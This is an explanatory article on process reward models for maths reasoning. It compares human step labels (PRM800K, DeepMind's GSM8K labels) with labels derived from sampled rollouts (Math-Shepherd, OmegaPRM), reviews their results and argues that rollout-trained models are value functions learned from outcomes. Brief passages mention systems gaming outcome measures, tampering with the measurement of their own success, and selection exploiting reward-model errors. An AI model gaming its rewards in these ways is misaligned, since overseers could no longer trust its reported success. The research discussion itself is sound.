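# Process reward models trained on rollout success: are they outcome supervision under another name?

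## Supervising answers and supervising steps

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a solution written by a language model. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions, find mistakes, and train the language model. A PRM learns to score from labelled examples. In the best-known early work, people read and labelled each step. Many developers now generate the labels automatically, using a method that Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). A language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as good if continuations reach the correct final answer. *Math-Shepherd* describes this as automatic process supervision, meaning supervision of the reasoning as well as its result, but the final answer is the only outside information used to make the labels.

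### Solutions, policies and reward models

Language models do better at mathematics when they write out their working. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) found that a model with six billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of grade-school problems when it wrote full solutions, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. A step is one segment of this working, usually a line or a short paragraph.

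*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one model's attempt at a problem from the GSM8K dataset. A man named Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model first correctly multiplied three outings by two masks to get six masks a day. It then wrote, nonsensically, that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", but still multiplied six by two and gave the correct answer, 12.

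The language model that writes a solution is called the policy. Given a prefix, meaning the problem and all the steps so far, it writes the next step. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by having it make many attempts, giving each a number called the reward, and adjusting the policy so that attempts like the high-reward ones become more likely.

A program can compute the reward directly if there is an answer key. Otherwise a reward model, usually another language model, has to estimate it. Reward models are also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to a problem and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Cobbe and colleagues usually sampled 100 solutions per problem. Their results improved up to about 400 samples and then began to decline, which they attributed to the growing chance of finding an incorrect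 solution that the reward model scores highly.

Cobbe and colleagues trained an outcome reward model (ORM), which estimates whether a solution's final answer is correct. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the key. Under this rule, the solution about the masks counts as a good example to learn from. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that some solutions labelled correct reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

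A PRM gives a score to every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the two kinds of reward side by side. In slightly simplified notation, with *x* for the problem and *s* for the steps, they are:

$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}\{\text{final answer correct}\} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The outcome reward is 1 or 0, and it arrives once. The process reward adds up one term per step, and each term depends on the problem and on the steps up to that point. The formula leaves open what each term measures. It could be whether the step is correct, as a competent reader would judge it. It could also be the chance that the solution will end well, which is a value function:

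$$V(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The probability depends on which policy writes the remaining steps, since a strong policy recovers from positions where a weak one fails. In the masks example, a careful reader would mark the nonsensical line as wrong, but the probability after that line is close to 1 for almost any policy because the text already contains the number 12.

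Authors use the name PRM for both quantities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the step reward as the probability of a correct final answer given the steps so far. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the same quantity, explicitly in preference to a correctness label for the single step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) mention both uses in a footnote and choose step correctness. Readers can therefore infer from the name that every step gets a score, but not where the labels came from.

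Scoring every step does not distinguish a PRM from an ORM either. Cobbe and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the final result after every token (a word or a fragment of one), and they described this as a "token-level value function". Uesato and colleagues trained an ORM and a PRM that differed mainly in the source of their labels. Both models predicted "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The ORM's label recorded whether the finished solution had reached the reference answer, while the PRM's label recorded whether a human reader had found the steps so far to be correct.

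### Where the distinction came from

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out the contrast in April 2022 in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought was then building a research assistant called Elicit, and the essay explains its approach. They credited most of any new ideas to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. The essay describes a spectrum of systems. At one end, developers build systems from task decompositions that people can understand, and they supervise the reasoning steps directly. At the other end, developers optimise systems end to end and supervise only the final results. The essay's example of trust in a process is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they had no record of similar launches.

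They expected most real systems to fall between pure outcome supervision and pure process supervision. For example, an AI adviser for business decisions could learn from eventual returns, which is outcome supervision, or imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor in advance, which is process supervision. A mixed version would imitate actions that people chose in advance, but use a prediction of long-term results to choose between equally sensible ones. A PRM that learns from sampled completions resembles the predictive part of the mixed version, but nothing in its labels corresponds to the supervisor's judgement in advance.

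Ought preferred process supervision for two reasons. Outcome data for long-range forecasting or policy decisions are hard or impossible to get, so supervising the steps may be the only option. And where an outcome measure exists, a capable system may learn to game it.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind studied the distinction experimentally, to their knowledge the first to do so under these names. They defined outcome-based approaches as supervising the final result, and process-based approaches as supervising each step of the reasoning, including the last step, which states the result. They added a qualification that later work has often overlooked. A person evaluating an intermediate step may assess the step itself or defer to an assessment of what it led to, so feedback on every step can still be outcome-based.

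One argument for process supervision in mathematics is that step labels provide more information than outcome labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, point out that an outcome label on a failed solution shows only that there is an error somewhere. A reward model trained on such labels must infer where the error is, a difficulty known as credit assignment. This difficulty is worst on hard problems, where most attempts contain an error and one more "incorrect" label adds little information. A step label locates the error and shows how many steps before it were correct.

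Another reason to supervise steps is that it favours reasoning people can follow, because judges have to understand steps to select good ones. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where a correct answer with an incomprehensible explanation may do a student more harm than good.

Some solutions reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, like the one about the masks. Uesato and colleagues measured these separately as trace error, which is the share of solutions with at least one wrong step among those with a correct final answer. They did so because a wrong final answer is easy to catch and discard, whereas a bad argument for a right answer passes every easy check. Outcome supervision rewards such an argument in full. They also argued that process feedback weakens an agent's incentive to tamper with the measurement of its own success, a concern that matters more outside mathematics.

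OpenAI drew on several of these points in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), its announcement of the work by Lightman's team. OpenAI wrote that process supervision directly trains a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans". The phrase implies that a human has endorsed something, so it matters what the human judges had to do.

### What the human judges had to do

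Uesato and colleagues showed each judge the problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and the model's solution, and asked them to identify the first step with a "major mistake", if any. The instructions defined this as a step that expresses incorrect information or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers then labelled every step before the first major mistake as correct, and the mistaken step and all later ones as incorrect.

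In this definition, the part about incorrect information concerns only the step itself, while the part about undoing concerns whether the step can lead to a correct solution. Suppose the model had begun the mask problem by saying that it would count the outings and report that number. This says nothing false about Tyrion, but the model would have to take it back before reaching a correct solution, so a judge should mark it. To see this, the judge, who has the reference solution, must consider how the model's solution could continue. Human step labels were therefore partly forward-looking from the beginning. But the judge was asked whether a correct solution remained possible, not how often a particular language model would reach one.

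The dataset was small, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. The policy's most common answer to each of these problems had been wrong. The researchers accepted 21 of 91 candidate judges after a qualification test, and later removed the work of four whose agreement with other judges was below 75%. On the remaining training data, judges agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, though the filtering slightly inflates this figure.

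Agreement was much weaker on solutions with a correct final answer, which the team used to measure trace error. Judges gave the same verdict on 87% of them, but most such solutions are sound, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer usually has one clear mistake, while a fault in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. In one of their examples, a judge rejected a solution because of a blank line before the answer, but the researchers would have accepted it. Human judgement was therefore least reliable on right answers reached by wrong steps, where it can add the most to an answer key.

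Lightman and colleagues worked on a larger scale and with harder material. Their problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems at high-school level, and a model that they had built from GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step to a line. Judges gave each step one of three labels:

| Label | What the step had to be |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, with only computations that a reader can easily verify |
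| Positive | All of the above, and a step that makes progress towards the solution |
| Negative | Anything else |

The paper's main text describes the neutral label slightly differently, as a label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading remark or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. Under either description, the researchers could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

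Lightman and colleagues gave the judges the correct final answer, because it sometimes helped judges clear up their own misunderstandings, but withheld the reference solution to avoid biasing them towards one route. Judging "progress" again involves looking ahead, though less far than under the DeepMind definition. Under the full instructions, which OpenAI published with the labels, judges could give the top mark to a reasonable attempt that turned out to be the wrong direction, as long as this was not immediately obvious. They were to mark a step into an obvious dead end as bad. The standard was roughly what a smart person might sensibly try at that point.

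In nearly all the data, labelling stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both methods then give the same information about a correct solution, and step labels add only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. Stopping there also saved labour. Another reason, given by Gadetsky and colleagues, is that the correctness of a step can become ambiguous once it builds on an error.

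The result was PRM800K, a public dataset whose training portion has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions, and includes quality-control items and steps that judges could not finish. About 5% of the labels come from an early phase in which judges compared alternative next steps and could write their own, which proved slow and repetitive. In the main phase, the researchers mostly showed judges "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their best PRM so far scored highly despite a wrong final answer. They chose these because each contained at least one mistake that the PRM had missed. They retrained the PRM after each of ten rounds.

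As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions in PRM800K end correctly, although 73.1% of the steps are correct. The dataset has many examples of where a failed solution goes wrong, but far fewer solutions in which a judge could have caught bad reasoning behind a right answer. Results from PRM800K are therefore better evidence about the benefit of locating errors than about the benefit of refusing credit to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

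Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict the judge's label after each step. For best-of-N selection, they multiplied the step probabilities together, so a solution's score estimates the probability that every step is correct.

### The price of a human label

Outcome labels cost almost nothing where an answer key exists, because a program can compare final answers. Step labels require a person who can follow the argument. In a talk about the project, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision* (2023), Hunter Lightman said that the team ended up recruiting doctoral students in mathematics and physics who wanted work similar to a teaching assistantship at slightly better pay. He called a million labels "really expensive" to gather. The team could afford to collect human labels at full scale only once, so for its controlled comparisons it used the large PRM instead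 of people to label solutions for smaller models.

Lightman also explained why the cost would not go away. The price of human data rises in proportion to the amount, and harder mathematics needs annotators who are harder to find, because only someone who can judge a solution to an olympiad problem can label its steps. Gadetsky and colleagues, writing in May 2026, still give the expense of expert labels for every step as the main obstacle to PRMs.

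Lightman and colleagues wrote that there was "no simple way to automate process supervision". Within months, Wang and colleagues proposed one. They defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer" and estimated it by sampling completions and checking the answers. They conceded that this definition introduces some noise, as outcome labels do, but reported that they could still train a good PRM with it.

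After this change, the labels still attach to single steps, so they may still help locate a mistake. But no human judge reads the steps, and under this definition the line that says there are two days in a day would almost certainly get a good label, because its completions would end with the answer 12. Does a step score derived from final answers still supervise the process?

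## How sampled completions label a step, and the case for calling it process supervision

The researchers who first made step labels this way thought that it does. Their argument depends on how the labels come about.

### The Math-Shepherd procedure

The method needs problems with known answers and two language models. The first model writes solutions. The second, the completer, picks up a solution partway and carries it through to a final answer. Each such continuation is a rollout. *Math-Shepherd* turns rollouts into labels in five stages:

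1. Sample solutions to each problem. The team trained models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, drew 15 solutions per problem from each, and threw out duplicates. This gave about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.
2. Cut each solution into steps, normally at the line breaks.
3. Take the prefix that ends with the step in question and have the completer continue it N times. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. The team used N = 8, with LLemma-7B, an open model for mathematics, as the completer.
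4. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the reference answer.
5. Compute a label for the step from the number of matches.

There are two ways to do the last stage. Write $a_1, \dots, a_N$ for the final answers of the rollouts from step *i*, and $a^*$ for the reference answer. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds, and the soft label is the fraction that succeed:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = a^*\}$$

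The soft label keeps more information but is a noisy estimate. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* treats it as a count of successes in N trials, because a second batch of rollouts from the same prefix could give a different count. If a completer truly succeeds half the time, a soft label based on eight rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

The hard label has a different rationale. One successful rollout from a prefix shows that the answer can still be reached from it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* that, leaving false positives aside, a prefix in logical reasoning should count as correct if even one rollout from it reaches the answer.

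The PRM then learns to predict the labels. After each step of a solution with *M* steps it outputs a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - r_i) \,\big]$$

For a step with label 1, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.3. For a step with a soft label of 0.375, the loss is lowest when the score is also 0.375. After training, the PRM needs neither the completer nor the reference answer, so it can score solutions to problems without an answer key.

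The Math-Shepherd team trained on hard labels mainly for convenience, since a language model can learn them as two special words, one for "has potential" and one for "no potential", without any change to its design. The team reported no substantial difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels. But Luo and colleagues found that, on a small test set of steps from MATH problems, their PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly after training on soft labels and 63.3% after training on hard labels.

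To compare whole solutions, *Math-Shepherd* scores each one by its lowest-scoring step, so a single bad step gives a solution a low score however good the rest is. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) independently developed the same labelling method and called it model-induced process supervision, or MiPS. With a verifier trained on soft labels, it found that scoring a solution by its highest-scoring step worked better than using the lowest.

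Their explanation is that an imperfect completer often fails from sound prefixes, so soft labels are too low and a low score is weak evidence of a mistake. Hard labels err in the other direction. In a test on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, soft labels gave 80.3% accuracy when solutions were ranked by their highest step score, and hard labels gave 79.2% when solutions were ranked by their lowest. Swapping the ranking methods gave about 78% for both types of label.

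### Three steps and their labels

An invented example shows how the labels can differ from a person's. The problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5, and 66 multiples of both, so the answer is 333 + 200 − 66 = 467. The completer is a small model that handles short sums well but makes mistakes in long calculations. It draws eight rollouts from each of three steps, each from a different solution.

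The first solution begins, "There are 333 multiples of 3." Six rollouts reach 467, and two forget to subtract the numbers that count twice.

The second solution begins the same way and continues, "There are 201 multiples of 5." Five rollouts use the wrong figure and answer 468. The other three divide 1,000 by 5 again, get 200, and reach the correct answer.

The third solution begins, "Count the numbers divisible by neither 3 nor 5, taking each last digit in turn." This method is valid. There are eight possible last digits, with 100 numbers each, of which 33 or 34 are multiples of 3. Excluding those multiples leaves 533 numbers, and 1,000 − 533 = 467. But the method requires eight nearly identical counts, and the completer makes a mistake somewhere in every rollout.

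| Step | Successful rollouts | Hard label | Soft label | Human-judged label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are 333 multiples of 3" | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 | Correct |
| "There are 201 multiples of 5" | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.375 | Incorrect |
| "Count the numbers divisible by neither…" | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Correct |

The hard label matches the human judge's only on the first step. The soft label is higher for the first step than for the second, as it should be, but lowest for the third. A judge following DeepMind's instructions would accept the third step, because it contains nothing false and the solver doesn't have to undo it.

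The third step's zero may also be partly due to chance. If the completer could finish this route one time in ten, all eight rollouts would still fail 43% of the time. A stronger completer might turn the label into a 1 without any change to the step. More rollouts would help here too, but they would also give the completer more chances to repair wrong steps, so hard labels can become less accurate as N grows.

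*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case like the second solution, in which a completer reached the correct answer despite an obvious error in the sixth step. To correct for such repairs, the method divides the success rate after a step by the success rate from the bare problem, and accepts the step only if the ratio is above 0.5. (It weights rollouts by the probability the model gave them, whereas Math-Shepherd simply counts them.) Suppose the completer solves the bare counting problem six times in eight. By simple counting, the ratio for the wrong step is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, so the step fails the test, but the sound step on the hard route still gets a zero.

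### Finding the first error by binary search

Labelling this way takes a lot of computation because every step needs its own rollouts. Sun and colleagues found that most Math-Shepherd solutions have around five steps. With 440,000 solutions and eight rollouts per step, that makes roughly 18 million rollouts. Luo and colleagues, at Google, described the method as "prohibitively expensive to scale" and designed the OmegaPRM algorithm to reduce the computation.

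They began from the suggestion by Lightman and colleagues that a PRM needs labels only up to the first wrong step. For a solution with a wrong final answer, the task is then to find that step. Suppose that at least one rollout succeeds from every prefix without an error, and none succeeds from a prefix with one. The hard labels along the solution then form a run of ones followed by a run of zeros, and the first error is where they change. It is not necessary to label every step to find this point:

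1. Draw *k* rollouts from the midpoint of the solution.
2. If any succeeds, the first error is in the second half. If none succeeds, it is in the first half.
3. Split that half at its own midpoint and repeat until one step is left.

In an illustration by Luo and colleagues, the search first tests after step 4, where a quarter of the rollouts succeed. It then tests after step 6, where half succeed, and after step 7, where none do, so step 7 is the first error.

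With *k* rollouts per test, testing every step of an *M*-step solution takes *kM* rollouts. Binary search halves the steps left to search with each test, so it needs only about $\log_2 M$ tests, or $k \log_2 M$ rollouts. At eight rollouts per test, a 16-step solution takes 32 rollouts instead of 128. Doubling the length to 32 steps adds one more test.

The saving depends on the assumption about which prefixes succeed. Luo and colleagues state it as "no false positives or negatives". In the counting example, suppose the wrong step about multiples of 5 is at the midpoint of a longer solution. Because its three rollouts succeed, the search moves to the second half, and every step up to and including the wrong one is labeled good. A misleading batch of rollouts affects only one label when each step is tested separately, but in a binary search it can misplace the error for the whole solution.

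To reduce this risk, Luo and colleagues first drew 32 rollouts for each question and discarded questions that the model solved in all or none of them. The model tends to recover from wrong steps on very easy questions and to fail even after correct steps on very hard ones.

OmegaPRM also reuses rollouts. Each one is a full solution, so if it ends in a wrong answer, the algorithm can search it for a first error as well. Solutions that branch from shared prefixes form a tree, and the algorithm has to choose which failed rollout to examine next. It favours rollouts that failed from a prefix where most others succeeded, since the model should have avoided those mistakes. For a rollout *r* from prefix *s*, with success rate MC(*s*), part of the ranking is:

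$$Q(s, r) = \alpha^{\,1-\text{MC}(s)} \cdot \beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L}$$

Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and *L* to 500 tokens. A failed rollout of 500 tokens scores 0.84 if the success rate at its prefix is 0.9, and 0.48 if the rate is 0.1. A second term favours prefixes that the search has seldom visited. The idea of favouring failed rollouts from prefixes with high success rates came from the "convincing wrong-answer" solutions that OpenAI showed to its human judges, but Luo and colleagues use the completer's success rate to judge what is convincing.

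With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues obtained 200,000 labels by testing every step and 15 million with OmegaPRM, 75 times as many. Binary search probably accounts for only a small part of this increase. Sun and colleagues measured its effect separately on 800 failed solutions averaging about ten steps. Checking the steps in order until the first error took 5.3 tests per solution, while binary search took 3.3 and generated 45% less text.

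OmegaPRM also differs from human labelling in what it counts as a step. Luo and colleagues treated any run of consecutive tokens as a possible step and aimed to cut each solution into about 16 pieces of similar length. They guessed that a PRM does not need steps that make sense on their own. A completer can continue from any point in a text, even halfway through a sentence, where a human judge would struggle to mark the step right or wrong.

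The basic method is still used. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), gives the soft-label formula as the standard account of automatic step labelling. *KV-PRM* (2026) applies tree search to groups of cooperating AI agents. It treats each agent's contribution as a step and gives it a label between −1 and 1, based on whether the group's final answers match the reference.

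### Why the inventors call it process supervision

Rollout labels count as process supervision under a common definition. Lightman and colleagues described process supervision as feedback for each intermediate reasoning step, which rollout labels provide. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which follows Math-Shepherd here, also separates process from outcome supervision by when the reward arrives. Neither definition includes where the reward comes from.

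Math-Shepherd also gives a more substantial reason. It argues that the purpose of reasoning is to help people or other agents reach a well-founded conclusion, so it defines a step's quality by its potential to lead to the right answer. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, in which game-playing programs evaluate a position by looking at how play could continue from it. Human judges also look ahead, as DeepMind's did when they considered whether the solver would have to undo a step.

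This definition is useful only if mistakes usually lower a step's potential. There is good reason to expect this in mathematics, because later calculations use the results of earlier ones. In the counting example, most rollouts repeated the wrong figure. Sun and colleagues checked the relationship on 1,000 steps from PRM800K. They found that people had more often marked a step correct when the success rate after it was higher relative to the rate from the problem alone, though some steps marked wrong still had successful rollouts.

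Rollout labels, like human step labels, can locate the error in a failed solution. In the solution whose first error is in step 7, they show that the correct answer could still be reached after step 6 but not after step 7. Rollouts use more computation to get this information from the same answer key that an ORM uses. By this argument, a PRM trained on rollout labels does more than repeat the final result at every step, though it could still be a value function.

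Rollouts also let developers label solutions from whichever model the PRM will score. Human-labelled datasets usually contain solutions from one model, and other models make different mistakes. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) describes an example. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K to score PaLM 2's solutions and found the data "largely ineffective". Even best-of-N selection could exploit the PRM's errors. They suspected this was because PaLM 2's solutions differed from the GPT-4 solutions in the dataset. They switched to rollout labels, with PaLM 2 as its own completer and 16 rollouts per step, and the new PRM consistently beat their ORM.

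Their explanation was a hypothesis, but a later result in the same paper supports it. When they trained a version of PaLM 2 to revise its own answers, the PRM worked less well on the revised solutions, and an ORM trained on those solutions did better. The match between PRM and policy may matter less on easy problems. In the MiPS paper, a PRM trained on GSM8K solutions from a small PaLM 2 model was used on solutions from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. It chose correct answers 89.1% of the time, compared with 88.0% for an ORM and 86.2% for majority voting, which takes the most common final answer.

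Rollout labels are cheaper than hiring doctoral students, but they take far more computation than outcome labels. The Math-Shepherd team considered their cost "significantly lower than human annotation", though it gave no figures. Sun and colleagues ran four A100 graphics processors for about 260 hours to make 50,000 labels, or about 75 seconds of processor time per label, even with a search designed to save computation. Snell and colleagues trained an ORM for their revision model because step labels would have taken too much computation. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports a method that computes step labels without rollouts, from the likelihoods that a model assigns to text, and reduces labelling time and computation by more than 80%.

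The method still needs people to write the problems and their reference answers. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation because it rules out tasks with no single right answer.

Human labels are noisy too. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that 30% of the annotated solutions for ProcessBench, a test of error finding, were discarded because annotators disagreed too much. The paper describes rollout labels as costly and noisy as well, and instead labels steps with programs that check formal logic and proofs. These labels depend neither on a reader's opinion nor on how the solution ends.

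### Results from 2023 and 2024

The main test in the 2023 Math-Shepherd experiments was best-of-256 selection. The ORM and the PRM were trained on the same sampled solutions and answer key, but the PRM's training also used the rollouts. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each method picked a correct final answer. MATH500 is the 500-problem subset of MATH that Lightman and colleagues used for testing.

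| Policy | Test | Majority voting | ORM | Math-Shepherd PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| LLemma-34B | MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM beat the ORM in all six comparisons. The gains were about one point on GSM8K and between 1.7 and 4.1 points on MATH500, where solutions are longer and locating an error is more useful. The smallest gain on MATH500 is eight or nine problems out of 500, so the consistency across policies is better evidence than any single figure.

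The team also tested the reward models on a Hungarian school-leaving exam with 33 questions and 100 points, where the solutions selected by the PRM earned 9 points more than those selected by the ORM. One question concerned a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by a fixed amount *d* each time. One solution gave the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15*d* instead of 108 + 15*d*. The ORM scored this solution at 0.84, above the 0.73 it gave to one with the right final answer. The PRM scored the faulty step at 0.53 and later steps at 0.38, and it selected the solution with the right answer.

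Labelling every step also produces many more labels from the same solutions, which could explain part of the PRM's advantage. To account for this, the MiPS team generated extra training data for its ORM. The PRM still did better, by 0.67 points on GSM8K, 4.16 on MATH and 0.92 on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems checked by hidden tests instead of a reference answer. On MATH, however, both reward models did worse than majority voting, which the MiPS team attributed to using a reward model smaller than the policy.

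Math-Shepherd also used its PRM for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The ORM rewarded the policy once per solution, while the PRM rewarded it after every step. Mistral-7B solved 77.9% of GSM8K problems before this training, 81.8% after PPO with the ORM, and 84.1% after PPO with the PRM. On MATH, its accuracy rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with the ORM and 33.0% with the PRM. LLaMA2-7B also improved more with the PRM, but on MATH the difference was only 0.8 points.

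Once training had improved the policy, the PRM was less useful for choosing among the policy's solutions. On MATH500 it picked a correct answer 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. The team thought the original reward model was no longer good enough for the stronger policy. A PRM can therefore become less suited to its policy as the policy learns, unless developers make new labels.

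These tests measure whether the PRM helps produce correct answers. To check the labels themselves, the team had people annotate 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. Hard labels agreed with the human annotations on 86% of the steps. Two earlier automatic methods, which compared each step with the steps of reference solutions, reached at most 75.6%.

The figure of 86% is encouraging, but it comes from a small sample of easy problems. With 160 steps, the margin of error is about five points either way. The completer in this test was LLaMA2-70B with four rollouts per step, but the much smaller LLemma-7B made the actual training labels, with eight. The team found that larger completers give better labels, and that a completer did much worse on problems left out of its training data. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems is therefore likely to be lower. The team did not run the same check on MATH, where the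 PRM's advantage was largest.

OmegaPRM followed in 2024. Luo and colleagues used it to make 1.5 million labels on MATH problems and trained PRMs to weight the votes in majority voting, with 64 solutions per problem. In their headline result, the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of this gain came from ordinary majority voting, which reached 67.2% on its own, and the PRM added the other 2.2 points. For the open model Gemma 2 27B, voting raised accuracy from 42.3% to 54.7%, and the PRM raised it to 58.2%. On GSM8K the PRM added 0.9 points for Gemini Pro and 1.6 for Gemma.

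Luo and colleagues also labelled Gemini's solutions by testing every step, as in Math-Shepherd. For Gemini Pro, a PRM trained on these labels did no better than majority voting on MATH500 and slightly worse on GSM8K, so labels made from the policy's own solutions were not enough to produce a gain here. One possible reason is that testing every step yields far fewer labels for the same computation.

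### The comparison with PRM800K

In *Math-Shepherd*'s results on MATH, the PRM trained on rollout labels also beat one trained on PRM800K. This comparison can't isolate the effect of human judgement on step labels, because the team named two other differences between the datasets. GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K, while the PRMs had to score solutions from open LLaMA models, whose errors may look different. The Math-Shepherd dataset was also four times as large. The team wrote that the effect of noise in its labels was "still undetermined" and called for a fuller comparison.

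With Gemini Pro on MATH500, OmegaPRM scored 69.4% against 67.6% for PRM800K, but this advantage is open to the same objections. OmegaPRM's dataset had nearly twice as many labels, and Gemini had written its solutions. Luo and colleagues also left a thorough comparison of human and automatic labels to future work.

Sun and colleagues later removed one of these differences. They trained PRMs from the same small base model on PRM800K and on the Math-Shepherd data, then used them to choose among 128 solutions from each of three policies that had contributed to neither dataset. The results on MATH500 favoured the human labels every time:

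| Policy | PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data | PRM trained on PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 34.6% | 35.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 48.8% | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.8% | 62.2% |

Neither dataset matched the policy in this test, and the human labels did better although there were fewer of them. But the solutions in the two datasets also differed. PRM800K contains GPT-4 mistakes that OpenAI selected to be convincing, and these may have been better training material than the mistakes of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

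## The view that these models are value functions trained on outcomes

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, concluded in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that rollout labels train a different kind of model from the one Lightman's team built. They reserve the name PRM for a model that judges whether the current step is correct, which does not depend on what the solver does next. Labels from sampled completions instead measure the chance of reaching the correct final answer, so training on them produces a value model. According to *SCAN* (2025), such a model estimates only the completer's potential to reach the answer, which can differ greatly from the correctness of the step.

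If this view is right, a PRM trained on rollouts and an ORM both predict whether the final answer will be correct. A short derivation shows how similar they are.

### From an outcome label to a rollout label

*V*(*h*) denotes the value of a prefix *h* under a given policy. To train their ORM, Uesato and colleagues labelled every step of a solution with the solution's final result. In *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) worked out what a model learns from such labels.

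Suppose the training data contain many solutions that begin with *h*. Some end correctly and give *h* the label 1, and the others give it the label 0. The model sees only *h* at this point, so it has to output one score *r* for all of them. Under squared-error loss, the best score is the average label, which approaches *V*(*h*) as the number of solutions grows. Cross-entropy loss leads to the same place. If a share *V* of the labels are 1, the expected loss is

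$$-V \log r - (1 - V)\log(1 - r)$$

and this is lowest at *r* = *V*. The ORM therefore learns a value function, although its labels are only ones and zeros.

Each rollout from *h* also succeeds with probability *V*(*h*), so the average of N rollouts has the same expectation. With π for the policy that wrote the training solutions, μ for the completer, and *z* for the copied outcome label:

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid h] = V^{\pi}(h) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[y^{\text{soft}} \mid h] = V^{\mu}(h)$$

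When the completer is the policy that wrote the solutions, the process label and the outcome label have the same expected value, so the two reward models have the same ideal output. The process label is less noisy because it averages N outcomes, while the outcome label is only one. If the true probability of success is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.43 for a single outcome and 0.15 for an average of eight.

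The match is exact even for a finite sample. Suppose six of eight rollouts from *h* succeed. Appending each rollout to the prefix gives eight full solutions, which could be used to train a per-step ORM. At *h*, the ORM's average loss over the eight is −(6/8) log *r* − (2/8) log(1 − *r*). A PRM trained on the soft label 0.75 has the same loss at that step, and so the same gradient with respect to *r*.

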